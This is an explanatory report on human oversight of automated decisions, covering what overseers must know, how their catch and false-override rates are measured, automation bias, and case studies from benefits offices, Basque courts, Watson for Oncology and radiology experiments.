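# Human Oversight of Automated Decisions: What Overseers Must Know and How Their Performance Is Judged

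## What an overseer does and what counts as doing it well

Human oversight of automated decisions means a person checks what a computer system decides, or is about to decide, and changes or stops the decision when it is wrong. Benefits agencies, banks, employers, insurers and hospitals use it as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for uses the law classes as high-risk. The practice is older than AI. People have supervised automatic controls in aviation and nuclear power for decades. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that their position is awkward, since an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better, then asks a person to make sure the machine is doing it well.

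### Automated decisions and the people who check them

A decision is automated when a computer system makes it using data about the individual case. The system may be a machine-learning model, which learns patterns from past cases, or a set of fixed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, covers both kinds in its 2025 briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. Its examples include benefit eligibility, credit approval, recruitment and medical diagnosis.

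When a person has the last word, it can be hard to tell whether a decision is still automated. In *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. A person's sign-off may not be enough to count as meaningful. In 2017 police in Durham, England, introduced a tool called HART, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) they frequently followed the tool. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation", and the EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat that system as if it decided alone.

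The overseer is the person who checks the decisions while the system is in use and has the authority to change or stop them. Usually the overseer is an employee of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Outside parties can also do the job, as a legal scholar notes in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 expert seminar. Engineers at the provider, the organisation that built the system, have a different task. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) excludes engineering decisions and the monitoring of system performance from oversight, even when the overseer also does them.

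Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use the word more broadly, to cover three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, someone corrects single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers watch for trends and retrain the model. In the compliance layer, officers enforce rules and contracts. The overseer in the strict sense works in the real-time layer. User and overseer are roles, so one radiologist can be both the user of a diagnostic tool and its overseer. The person affected by a decision is neither user nor overseer. A claimant, for example, can appeal against a refusal but has no duty to supervise the system that issued it.

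### One review from start to finish

Gaube and colleagues break a review into four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. In their hospital example, a radiologist notices an AI tool's error on a scan, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override the tool and changes its report. An overseer may also halt a process, flag a case or escalate it to someone with more authority or different expertise. If the same mistake keeps happening, the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and inform the vendor. When a system is mostly reliable, most reviews should end without any intervention.

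In a benefits office, for example, the system might refuse a claim and place the file, with a reason, in an overseer's queue. The overseer reads the claim and supporting documents, compares them with the stated reason and decides whether the rules support the refusal. They then approve, change or escalate the decision. Some organisations have overseers check every decision, and others only a sample. Sampling saves labour, but as the EDPS notes, the check then comes after the decision has taken effect, and an error in a file outside the sample may never be noticed.

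Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score the fraud risk of requests for an advance on a first payment of Universal Credit, a state benefit. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, the model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews all the relevant information and approves or declines the payment; the model does not decline any requests itself.

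### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that a person must meet four conditions to achieve it.

**Causal power** is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, the ability to disregard the ranking and report the problem may be enough. Overseers have only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button does not work or their workplace ignores their corrections. The EDPS describes a similar case in Poland, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisors had formal authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

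**Epistemic access** is knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. This knowledge must be good enough for the purpose but need not be perfect.

**Self-control** means the overseer can choose a course of action and follow through. An overseer can lose it when exhausted, or when the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board faulted both the driver's distraction and a system design that did too little to prevent it.

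**Fitting intentions** means the overseer wants to reduce the risk and gives due weight to the interests of the people concerned. An overseer with power, knowledge and self-control will still not be effective if they do not care about wrong decisions or have reasons to let them through.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they don't say how much is enough in a given setting. The conditions also overlap more than their definitions suggest. The EDPS replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate, and holds that fear of the employer's reaction reduces it. By that definition, the Polish advisors lacked agency as well as power.

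Sterz and colleagues do not list competence as a separate condition because it is a means of meeting the others. A competent person knows what to do and is able to do it. Competence mainly helps with epistemic access. For example, a physician with long experience of a disease will more readily see that a system has misdiagnosed it. An overseer may need to know about the subject under decision, the system, and the setting in which the system is used. Besides building expertise, training can teach people to notice their own lapses of attention or remind them what the job is for.

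Performance measures mainly affect the fourth condition. An overseer appraised on the number of files closed has a reason to close files, however well they know benefits law. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward overseers for quickly accepting a system's outputs. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices. The EDPS concludes that in theory they had the power and understanding to override the notices, but their targets favoured volume over accuracy, and many let notices through without proper review.

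A target can damage the other conditions too. An overseer with two minutes per file may not have time to find out what is in it. Making people answer for their work does not always improve their intentions either. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that a duty to explain oneself could make overseers more attentive, but that requiring a report after every override could have the opposite effect, because an overseer who doubts that their explanation will satisfy anyone may leave the system's decision alone. The effect would depend on which decisions the employer wants explained.

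### Automation bias

Even a willing and knowledgeable overseer may accept a system's output over their own knowledge or contrary evidence. This tendency is called automation bias, which the International AI Safety Report (2026) describes as over-reliance on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". An older definition by Mosier and colleagues, reproduced in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows the system's wrong advice.

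An overseer can make both commission and omission errors on the same benefits file. Suppose the system reads a single back payment as monthly income and refuses the claim. An overseer who accepts the figure makes a commission error. If the system also fails to flag a missing page of the bank statement, and the overseer doesn't look for it, the overseer makes an omission error.

Sterz and colleagues observe that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to turn one's attention to other tasks. Laziness is therefore a poor explanation for much of this inattention. If nothing bad follows for some time, the inattention can become a habit, which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". The DWP's arrangement for benefit advances removes part of the temptation to rely on the system. The employee sees no risk score, does not know that a model made the referral,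 and also receives cases from a control group, so receiving a case is weaker evidence of fraud. This approach suits a system that selects cases for review, but it is harder to apply when the overseer must check a refusal that the system has already made.

### The four results of a review

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the search for a system's errors as a problem in signal detection theory, a framework for judging how well people pick out a signal from noise. The signal here is a wrong decision. An overseer can catch an error by changing the decision, miss an error by leaving it, keep a correct decision, or change a correct decision, which is a false override.

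In a fictional example, a benefits office's system issues 1,000 refusals a week, of which 50 are wrong. Five overseers divide the files equally and spend ten minutes on each, so each person reviews 200 files in a little over 33 hours. They catch half of the wrong refusals and wrongly change 2% of the correct ones. For simplicity, every refusal is eventually either upheld or changed, even if an overseer escalates it first.

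| | Overseer changes the refusal | Overseer upholds the refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal is wrong | 25 (error caught) | 25 (error missed) | 50 |
| Refusal is correct | 19 (false override) | 931 (correct decision kept) | 950 |
| Total | 44 | 956 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- The error rate, written p, is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong: 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.
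- The catch rate is the share of those wrong decisions that the overseers correct: 25 out of 50, or 50%.
- The false override rate is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change: 19 out of 950, or 2%.
- The override rate is the share of all decisions that they change, rightly or wrongly: 44 out of 1,000, or 4.4%.

The override rate is p × h + (1 − p) × f, where p is the share of automated decisions that are wrong, h is the catch rate, and f is the false override rate. With p = 0.05, h = 0.5, and f = 0.02, the override rate is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.044.

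Without the overseers, 50 decisions a week would be wrong. With them, 44 are wrong, made up of 25 missed errors and 19 false overrides. About 167 hours of work therefore reduces the total by six. The overseers also change who bears the mistakes, because 25 people who would have been wrongly refused money now receive it, and 19 people receive money they were not entitled to. Whether that is a good exchange depends on a judgment about how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment.

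The catch rate depends on both sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong decisions from correct ones, and response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the same evidence. Signal detection theory measures the two separately, usually with d′ = Z(h) − Z(f) for sensitivity and c = −½[Z(h) + Z(f)] for response bias, where Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the five overseers, d′ is about 2.05 and c is about 1.03. The positive c means they want strong evidence before they call a refusal wrong.

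Suppose the same people lowered that threshold to zero without getting any better at telling good refusals from bad. They would catch about 42 of the 50 errors, but they would also wrongly change about 145 correct refusals. Judged by the catch rate alone, this would look like a great improvement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing how well job candidates work with AI, also uses signal detection theory to model checking tasks.

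Overall accuracy can mislead as well. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present than those working alone, which changed the mix of errors they made. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation needed about as much as those working alone. Judging word sets is very different from reviewing benefits files, and the participants were members of the public, so the shift may not be the same size in real oversight work. The experiment is still a reason to record missed errors and false overrides separately.

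All of these measures require knowing which decisions were wrong. In the example the number 50 is given, but a real office has to find it out. Langer and colleagues add that where the complaint is unfairness rather than inaccuracy, someone must first choose a standard of fairness. The record of reviews cannot show which decisions were wrong if the reviewer's own verdict is treated as correct. DWP's fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) counts a referral as correct when the human decision maker goes on to deny payment. If that employee wrongly turns down an honest claimant, the model and the employee both appear to have been right. To learn its catch rate, a deployer needs a separate check on which decisions were wrong, such as an independent re-examination of a sample of files, including files that the overseers left unchanged.

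## The knowledge an overseer needs: the subject, the system and the setting

An overseer can have the time and authority to change a decision and still not recognise that it is wrong. To recognise an error, an overseer must know about the subject being decided (domain knowledge), the system that produced the decision, and the setting in which the organisation uses that system (the operating environment). A benefits officer may know the law thoroughly but not know which documents the software reads, or that the claim form changed last month.

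*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives examples of errors that a person can catch. An algorithm treats an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma. An algorithm draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. An algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. Correcting these errors takes little technical skill, but the overseer has to know something that the algorithm did not take into account.

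### Knowing the subject

To check for domain knowledge, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks whether overseers could make the decision without the algorithm. It also proposes an exercise in which overseers decide several cases before seeing any output, and the organisation then compares their decisions with the algorithm's. The exercise is meant to test whether overseers have room for their own judgement, but it would also reveal an overseer who cannot decide a case unaided.

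An overseer with domain knowledge can spot errors in a file because they know what a normal one looks like. If a lost decimal point turns €1,250.00 into €125,000, an officer who handles such claims every day will suspect a typing mistake. The same officer can notice that the reason for a refusal contradicts a document, or that the system has applied the wrong rule.

Overseers can find it hard to defend this knowledge against an algorithm's score. In another of the Dutch examples, an interviewer concludes from experience that a job candidate lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has scored the candidate's cover letter 9. The interviewer may start to doubt a judgement that they cannot explain as neatly as a score. Sometimes the doubt is justified, since people have biases that an algorithm may not share. An overseer can defend a judgement more easily by pointing to a specific fact or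 rule than by saying that something feels off. Experiments can measure how much expertise raises the catch rate, but an overseer without domain knowledge has little basis for calling any single decision wrong.

### Knowing the system

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects an overseer to understand, at least in general terms, how the algorithm arrives at its results. It asks about the data and factors the algorithm uses and whether the overseer knows basic statistics. A rule-based system is easier to understand than a machine-learning model because a person can follow the steps from the input to the result, while in a machine-learning model the link between the two may be too complex for anyone to follow.

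Overseers who know which inputs a system uses can look for relevant facts elsewhere. If the software never reads the letters that claimants attach, those letters are the best place to find a fact it has missed. The system's weak points are harder to learn. The EDPS warns that explanations of a system's routine decisions may not reveal its limits in unusual cases, and that a coherent explanation can give users false confidence. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their accuracy fell significantly when they saw incorrect recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations.

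According to the Dutch draft, a risk score of 0.5 means little unless the overseer knows what it is based on and how it compares with other scores. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much can depend on the way a system produces its score. Yorke had GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, sort 1,200 questions to Britain's prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the set-up. All eight matched human coders' labels about equally often, between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time.

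Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sends any output with a score below 0.99 to a human reviewer. In the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs. Of the outputs it left alone, 83.6% matched the human label, compared with 69.6% of all outputs, so the score helped identify doubtful cases. When the model had to write out its reasoning first, the same rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, and the rest were hardly more accurate than the whole set. The procedure sometimes took the score from a point in the text before the final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in that answer, and a reviewer who saw only the score could not have known this.

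Running the system again is a weak check too. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. The coders may be wrong about some of these, but the eight set-ups used the same model, so their answers are not independent.

Overseers need basic statistics because a warning that catches most errors can still be wrong in most of the cases it marks. Suppose the fictional benefits office adds a flag that marks 80% of wrong refusals and 10% of correct ones. In a week it marks 40 of the 50 wrong refusals and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so only 40 of the 135 marked files, about 30%, contain an error. An overseer who reads "detects 80% of errors" as "80% likely to be an error" will override many correct refusals.

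To interpret a flag, the overseer needs a rough idea of the system's current error rate, which can change with the setting. The share of flagged decisions that are wrong is p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × q), where p is the error rate, s is the share of wrong decisions that are flagged, and q is the share of correct decisions that are flagged. With p = 0.05, s = 0.8 and q = 0.1, about 30% of flagged decisions are wrong (0.04 / 0.135). If the error rate rose to 20% while s and q stayed the same, about 67% would be wrong (0.16 / 0.24).

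### Knowing the setting

Designers make assumptions about where people will use their products, as when carmakers assume temperatures that humans can survive. The EDPS warns against expecting automated systems to operate only in the conditions their designers assumed. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot crashed fatally after failing to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The EDPS attributes the failure to lighting and obstacles that were underrepresented in the system's training data.

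In an office, the equivalent problem often starts with how data enter the system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a civil servant who once assessed a family's finances by talking to them at home and now has to rely on an online form, which loses anything it has no box for. An overseer who knows the form will understand that a blank address may be meant to protect someone rather than to conceal something. One who knows that the warehouse clock records arrivals but not medical appointments will ask why an employee was late before accepting that they work badly.

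An overseer also needs to know who is missing from the data. A system built on data from one group of people may work badly for others, and this won't be visible in an individual file. Sterz and colleagues add that an overseer sometimes needs to know social or cultural norms to assess a risk correctly.

The overseer must also know what consequences an output will have. Two refusals may look identical on the screen even though one delays a small grant and the other leaves a family unable to pay its rent. The Dutch draft notes that asking someone for more information as part of a check can also be a heavy burden on them, so overseers should learn when contact is useful and what the alternatives are.

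Finally, the setting changes after the provider builds the system. Laws, forms, medicines and the people who apply can all change while the software stays the same. An overseer who learned the system thoroughly two years ago may now trust it in cases it no longer handles well.

### One wrong refusal, checked three ways

The table matches common types of error to the knowledge that exposes them.

| What went wrong | Example | Knowledge that exposes it |
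|---|---|---|
| A value in the file is implausible | A misplaced comma makes an ordinary sum look like fraud | Subject: what such sums normally are |
| The system applies a rule wrongly | A single back payment counts as monthly income | Subject: what the rules count as income |
| The system leaves out a relevant input | The software adds up deposits without reading their descriptions | System: which data it uses |
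| The overseer misreads a score | "Detects 80% of errors" passes for "80% likely to be an error" | System: what the score measures, with basic statistics |
| A field is blank for a good reason | The claimant's address is protected | Setting: how the register treats such addresses |
| The explanation lies outside the data | A late employee was at the dentist | Setting: what the time records leave out |
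| Conditions have changed | A new type of payment appears in claimants' accounts | Setting: what is new; system: when the provider last updated it |

Suppose the benefits office's system refuses a claimant because her income last month was €2,400 and the limit is €1,600. She received her usual wage of €900 and a €1,500 back payment from her employer, covering five months. The office's rules spread a back payment over the months it covers, which adds €300 to each month and brings her income to €1,200. An overseer who knows that rule and opens the bank statement will see that the refusal is wrong.

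An overseer with only domain knowledge corrects this file and moves on. One who also knows that the software adds up each month's deposits without reading their descriptions will realise that the mistake must recur whenever someone receives a large back payment. If the overseer has also heard that a big local employer settled a pay dispute last month, they will expect a cluster of such refusals.

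Suppose 16 of the week's 50 wrong refusals have this cause. Each of the five overseers sees about three of them among 200 files, too few to stand out. If the overseers catch half of these errors, as usual, they correct eight. If one of them recognises the cause and the office searches every refusal for back payments, it can correct all 16. This raises the week's total from 25 errors caught to 33, and the catch rate from 50% to 66%, without any overseer getting better at judging individual files.

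### A risk score in the Basque courts

Police in the Basque Country, in northern Spain, use a questionnaire called the EPV to estimate the risk of severe violence by a current or former partner. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* dates its first use to January 2007 and its revision to 2010. Officers answer 20 questions about the couple, the violence and the suspect. The answers add up to a score, which the police send to the court with their report. A judge then decides whether to impose measures such as a restraining order. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the results.

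In one case the tool rated a woman's ex-husband as low risk, but the judge thought the risk was high. The man had made no death threats, but he walked around her building and rang her entryphone, and the stalking was harming her mental health and her daughter's. The questionnaire did not cover this behaviour. The judge knew enough about the subject to doubt the score, but he could not find out what the score was based on.

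A judge in that position would want to know which behaviours the questions leave out and whether officers left any questions unanswered, since the revised version can fill those gaps with averages. The setting matters as much, because the developers built the tool from data on men already reported to the police. "Low risk" therefore means low compared with other reported men, but a judge could easily take it to mean almost no risk. In the developers' pilot data, 801 of 1,081 men fell below the proposed cutoff, and 140 of those 801, about 17%, were in the group that had committed severe violence.

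Those pilot figures are in dispute. *Misconceptions about intimate partner violence risk assessment algorithm in the Basque Country* (2025) objects that critics used them to judge a tool that has since changed, and distinguishes the version published in 2010 from the system in use since May 2013. It also faults the critics for drawing general conclusions from one professional's account, and holds that research favours such tools over personal opinion. The objection about versions is strong, because the pilot figures cannot show how often the current system misses a severe case. A judge who relied on them would make a new mistake about the system. Nor can one judge's experience show how many others lack training. The reply nevertheless recommends better risk reports and training for judicial professionals, so both sides accept the need for system knowledge.

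### Watson for Oncology abroad

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments to doctors, drawing on medical literature and the expertise of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. It sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. According to KFF Health News' summary, *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, the documents attributed the problem largely to training on a small number of "synthetic" cases, meaning invented patients. IBM disputed the account.

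It is doubtful that this advice affected anyone's treatment. The EDPS writes that in some cases doctors gave patients potentially harmful treatments, but Morris (2018) reported in *Fortune* that no patients were harmed. According to Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the unsafe recommendations came from system testing and did not concern actual patients.

Studies in Asian hospitals give better evidence of what an overseer of Watson needed to know. In *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019) compared Watson's advice with that of specialists at a Korean hospital for 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer. The specialists chose a treatment that Watson labelled "recommended" in 41.5% of cases, and one labelled either "recommended" or "for consideration" in 87.7%.

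Many of the differences came from the setting. Korea's national health insurance did not cover some of the drugs Watson recommended. Korean doctors routinely used a regimen based on the drug S-1, which was not routine in the United States and was not among Watson's options. In 19 of the 38 cases without a match at the "recommended" level, the hospital chose S-1 alone after surgery and Watson recommended something else. An oncologist from New York who was new to Korean practice could have found Watson's advice reasonable.

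*Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that Watson's recommendations matched the treatments doctors used in China for 73.3% of 165 patients with advanced lung cancer. In 28 of the mismatches, the doctors had used icotinib or nedaplatin, two drugs approved in China but not in the United States. Once the researchers treated these as equivalent to similar drugs on Watson's list, agreement rose to 90.3%.

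Timing also affected the comparison. The doctors had treated these patients between 2014 and 2018, but the researchers used a 2019 version of Watson, which recommended immunotherapy drugs that China's regulator had not yet approved when the doctors made their choices. Only five patients had received a treatment from Watson's top category, and most of the agreement came from the "for consideration" list.

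The pattern extends beyond these two hospitals. A 2026 systematic review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, covers 26 studies of Watson. Agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83% and was generally lower where hospitals had limited access to the recommended therapies. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* links disagreement to regional guidelines in Thailand and to economic constraints in China.

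Agreement between Watson and doctors is a poor measure of correctness, because a mismatch doesn't show which of them chose better. Choi and colleagues note that no one had shown that following Watson's advice helped patients with advanced stomach cancer live longer. The studies do show that a treatment can be sound in one country and unavailable or unusual in another. To notice this, a doctor needs to know the local insurance rules and drug approvals as well as the disease.

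### Why checking can be harder than deciding

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that evaluating an algorithm can be more complex than the decision itself. An officer deciding a claim from scratch chooses which documents to read and forms a view of the case. An officer checking a refusal must also form a view of the case, and then work out how the system produced a different result, which may depend on data or calculations that the officer cannot see. According to the Dutch draft, an overseer without insight into the algorithm would essentially have to redo the whole assessment.

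The output also affects the person reading it. Sterz and colleagues describe how a high risk score for a defendant can act as an anchor, making a judge notice the evidence that fits the score. Someone who decides without the score does not have to resist this effect.

Speed and complexity also make oversight harder. In her 1983 paper, which the EDPS quotes, Bainbridge argued that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Her conclusion is too strong for a benefits file that an officer can reopen and recalculate. It fits better where a system draws on thousands of data points or outperforms its overseer.

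In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI they knew little about, which had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but they found this frustrating and decided they could not finish in time.

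On reflection, they preferred to check only some of the answers. Some suggested checking those with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to be weak, but they had no figures to confirm this. One participant looked for students who might fail because of an AI error, reasoning that a few extra marks would not hurt anyone. This participant used knowledge of the setting and found the work more satisfying than the others did.

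Participants said it would help to have a clearer account of their role and more information about the AI, such as its accuracy, its confidence in each mark and the passages it based the mark on. One said that having so little information about the system made it hard to concentrate on overseeing it. Two groups designed a screen with no accept or reject button for individual tests, so that users would not slip back into grading. Participants also wanted to do something meaningful and to discuss odd answers with colleagues. Some asked for an AI that behaved like a colleague, but Faas and colleagues warn that this may increase bias.

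These requests came from 12 students and researchers aged 20 to 32, and the analysis covers what they said and designed, not how many errors they caught. Some of the features they asked for may not work as hoped. For example, a confidence score would direct attention to the answers that need checking only if it tracked actual errors, which it barely did in one of Yorke's set-ups.

### Subject experts, oversight specialists or a team

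Employers can assign oversight to a subject expert, such as a doctor or benefits officer, or to an oversight specialist trained to detect AI failures. Faas and colleagues note that subject experts typically fill the role. The argument for using them is that only someone who could make a decision can tell whether it is right. A specialist in Watson's software might know exactly which drugs it covered but could not judge whether S-1 suited an elderly patient with kidney disease.

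One argument for specialist overseers is that they are more likely to notice recurring errors. A subject expert who works through one file at a time may correct the same mistake for months without suspecting a common cause. A specialist would compare files, ask when the provider last updated the system and know how to test a score. Specialists may also be more independent. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite the best candidates and make sure that an AI ranking is fair. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable, the two duties conflict, and the manager's intentions may no longer fit the oversight role. A separate overseer avoids that conflict but may know less about the job.

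When one person cannot master both fields, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a "team-in-the-loop", in which the people who make the substantive decisions work with colleagues who are experts in evaluating the algorithm. In the Basque case, such a colleague could have told the judge what the score left out. In the benefits office, five officers could keep reviewing files while a specialist looked for patterns in their corrections, such as the 16 back payments.

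A team costs more than a single overseer, and its members may disagree or assume that someone else has checked. The Dutch draft asks organisations to establish how the team cooperates, but it bases its argument for teams on the limits of one person's expertise, not on a trial comparing teams with single overseers. The argument is strongest in fields such as medicine, where both the subject and the system can take years to learn. If the system is simple and rule-based, a benefits officer who knows the rules, the inputs and the local circumstances may be able to oversee it alone.

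## Whether experts catch more of a system's errors than novices

Experts tend to catch more of a system's errors than novices do, but they still miss many. Researchers have tested this by giving people with different amounts of experience advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. Some experts also reject more of the correct advice, which cancels part of the benefit. Employers who appoint a senior doctor or benefits officer as an overseer usually assume that person's expertise will let them notice when the system is wrong, and these findings only partly support that assumption.

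Most direct comparisons of experts and novices come from medicine, where researchers can recruit people at different stages of the same career and check their answers against a reference diagnosis. An expert may give more correct answers than a novice even if a system's wrong suggestion sways both equally, because the expert was more likely to be right without the suggestion. To separate a person's skill from the influence of the advice, researchers have to record what people decide without it, and not all of the researchers did this.

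### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Early evidence that computer help could worsen skilled people's performance came from computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas on an image. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without it. According to the review *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 relatively easy cancers when they used the software. The six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers with the software, or about two more missed cancers each. Because that group had only six people, the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

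In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
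|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the very experienced radiologists correctly rated five or six of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and the inexperienced ones two or three. When the suggestions were right, the groups were almost equally accurate. An employer could therefore watch both groups work with a reliable system for a long time and see little difference between them. If the system were wrong in only 5% of cases, overall accuracy at these rates would be 76.7% for the inexperienced group and 80.5% for the very experienced group. That is a gap of 3.8 points, compared with 26 points on the cases that matter to an overseer, where the system is wrong.

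Self-doubt may explain some of the gap. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, that he had expected the AI to influence less experienced readers but was surprised that it also influenced highly experienced ones.

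Every mammogram in the experiment came with a suggestion, so it is unclear how well the same radiologists would have done alone. A wrong rating doesn't prove that the radiologist accepted the suggestion, since they may have rejected it and chosen another wrong category. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the product was simulated.

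Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with advice that was accurate in six and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

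Both groups performed much better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, radiologists by 40.1% and the other physicians by 37.5%, so expertise did not reduce the effect. Radiologists still caught more errors. About 28% of them got both cases with inaccurate advice right, compared with 17% of the other physicians, and 28% got both wrong, compared with 42%. These shares imply that radiologists reached the right diagnosis in about half of the cases with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians in about 38%.

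Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who got both misleading cases wrong "susceptible", but two cases are too few to establish that as a personal trait. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of catching each error, a quarter would miss both and a quarter would catch both by luck, which is close to what happened. The cases themselves are more informative, since wrong advice did particular damage when the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where readers are known to miss things. Specialist knowledge helps there because doctors who have it know where to take a second look.

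### The same readers with and without AI

More recent experiments fill one of the gaps by having people judge the same images alone and with AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). Each radiologist read the scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI tool and once without. In half the scans, the tool had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

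Without the tool, the three inexperienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 judgements about these harmless features that there was no aneurysm. With the tool, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of nine. The three moderately experienced readers went from 18 certain judgements to 14, which could be due to chance, and the three very experienced readers stayed at 19.

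The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the tool when it was right. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the tool, while the very experienced readers already found 94% alone. A novice who follows the system closely accepts its false findings along with its correct ones, so the net effect depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

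The experiment had only three readers at each level, so it can't show that experts are immune to wrong advice. It also tested only false alarms. Many readers trusted the tool to find every aneurysm, so even an expert might not look for one that it failed to mark. Experience may not remove outside pressure either. Two radiologists said the legal risk of ignoring a finding would make them feel compelled to follow it up even if they doubted it.

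In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI made their estimates more accurate on average. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (about 7%), a participant moved from the correct side of a clinically important 25% threshold to the wrong side when the AI was wrong. In 29, a correct AI estimate moved someone the other way.

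The 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right, so when people received wrong advice, they followed it more than 7% of the time. But nobody repeated the task without AI, and some of the 38 may have changed their estimate anyway.

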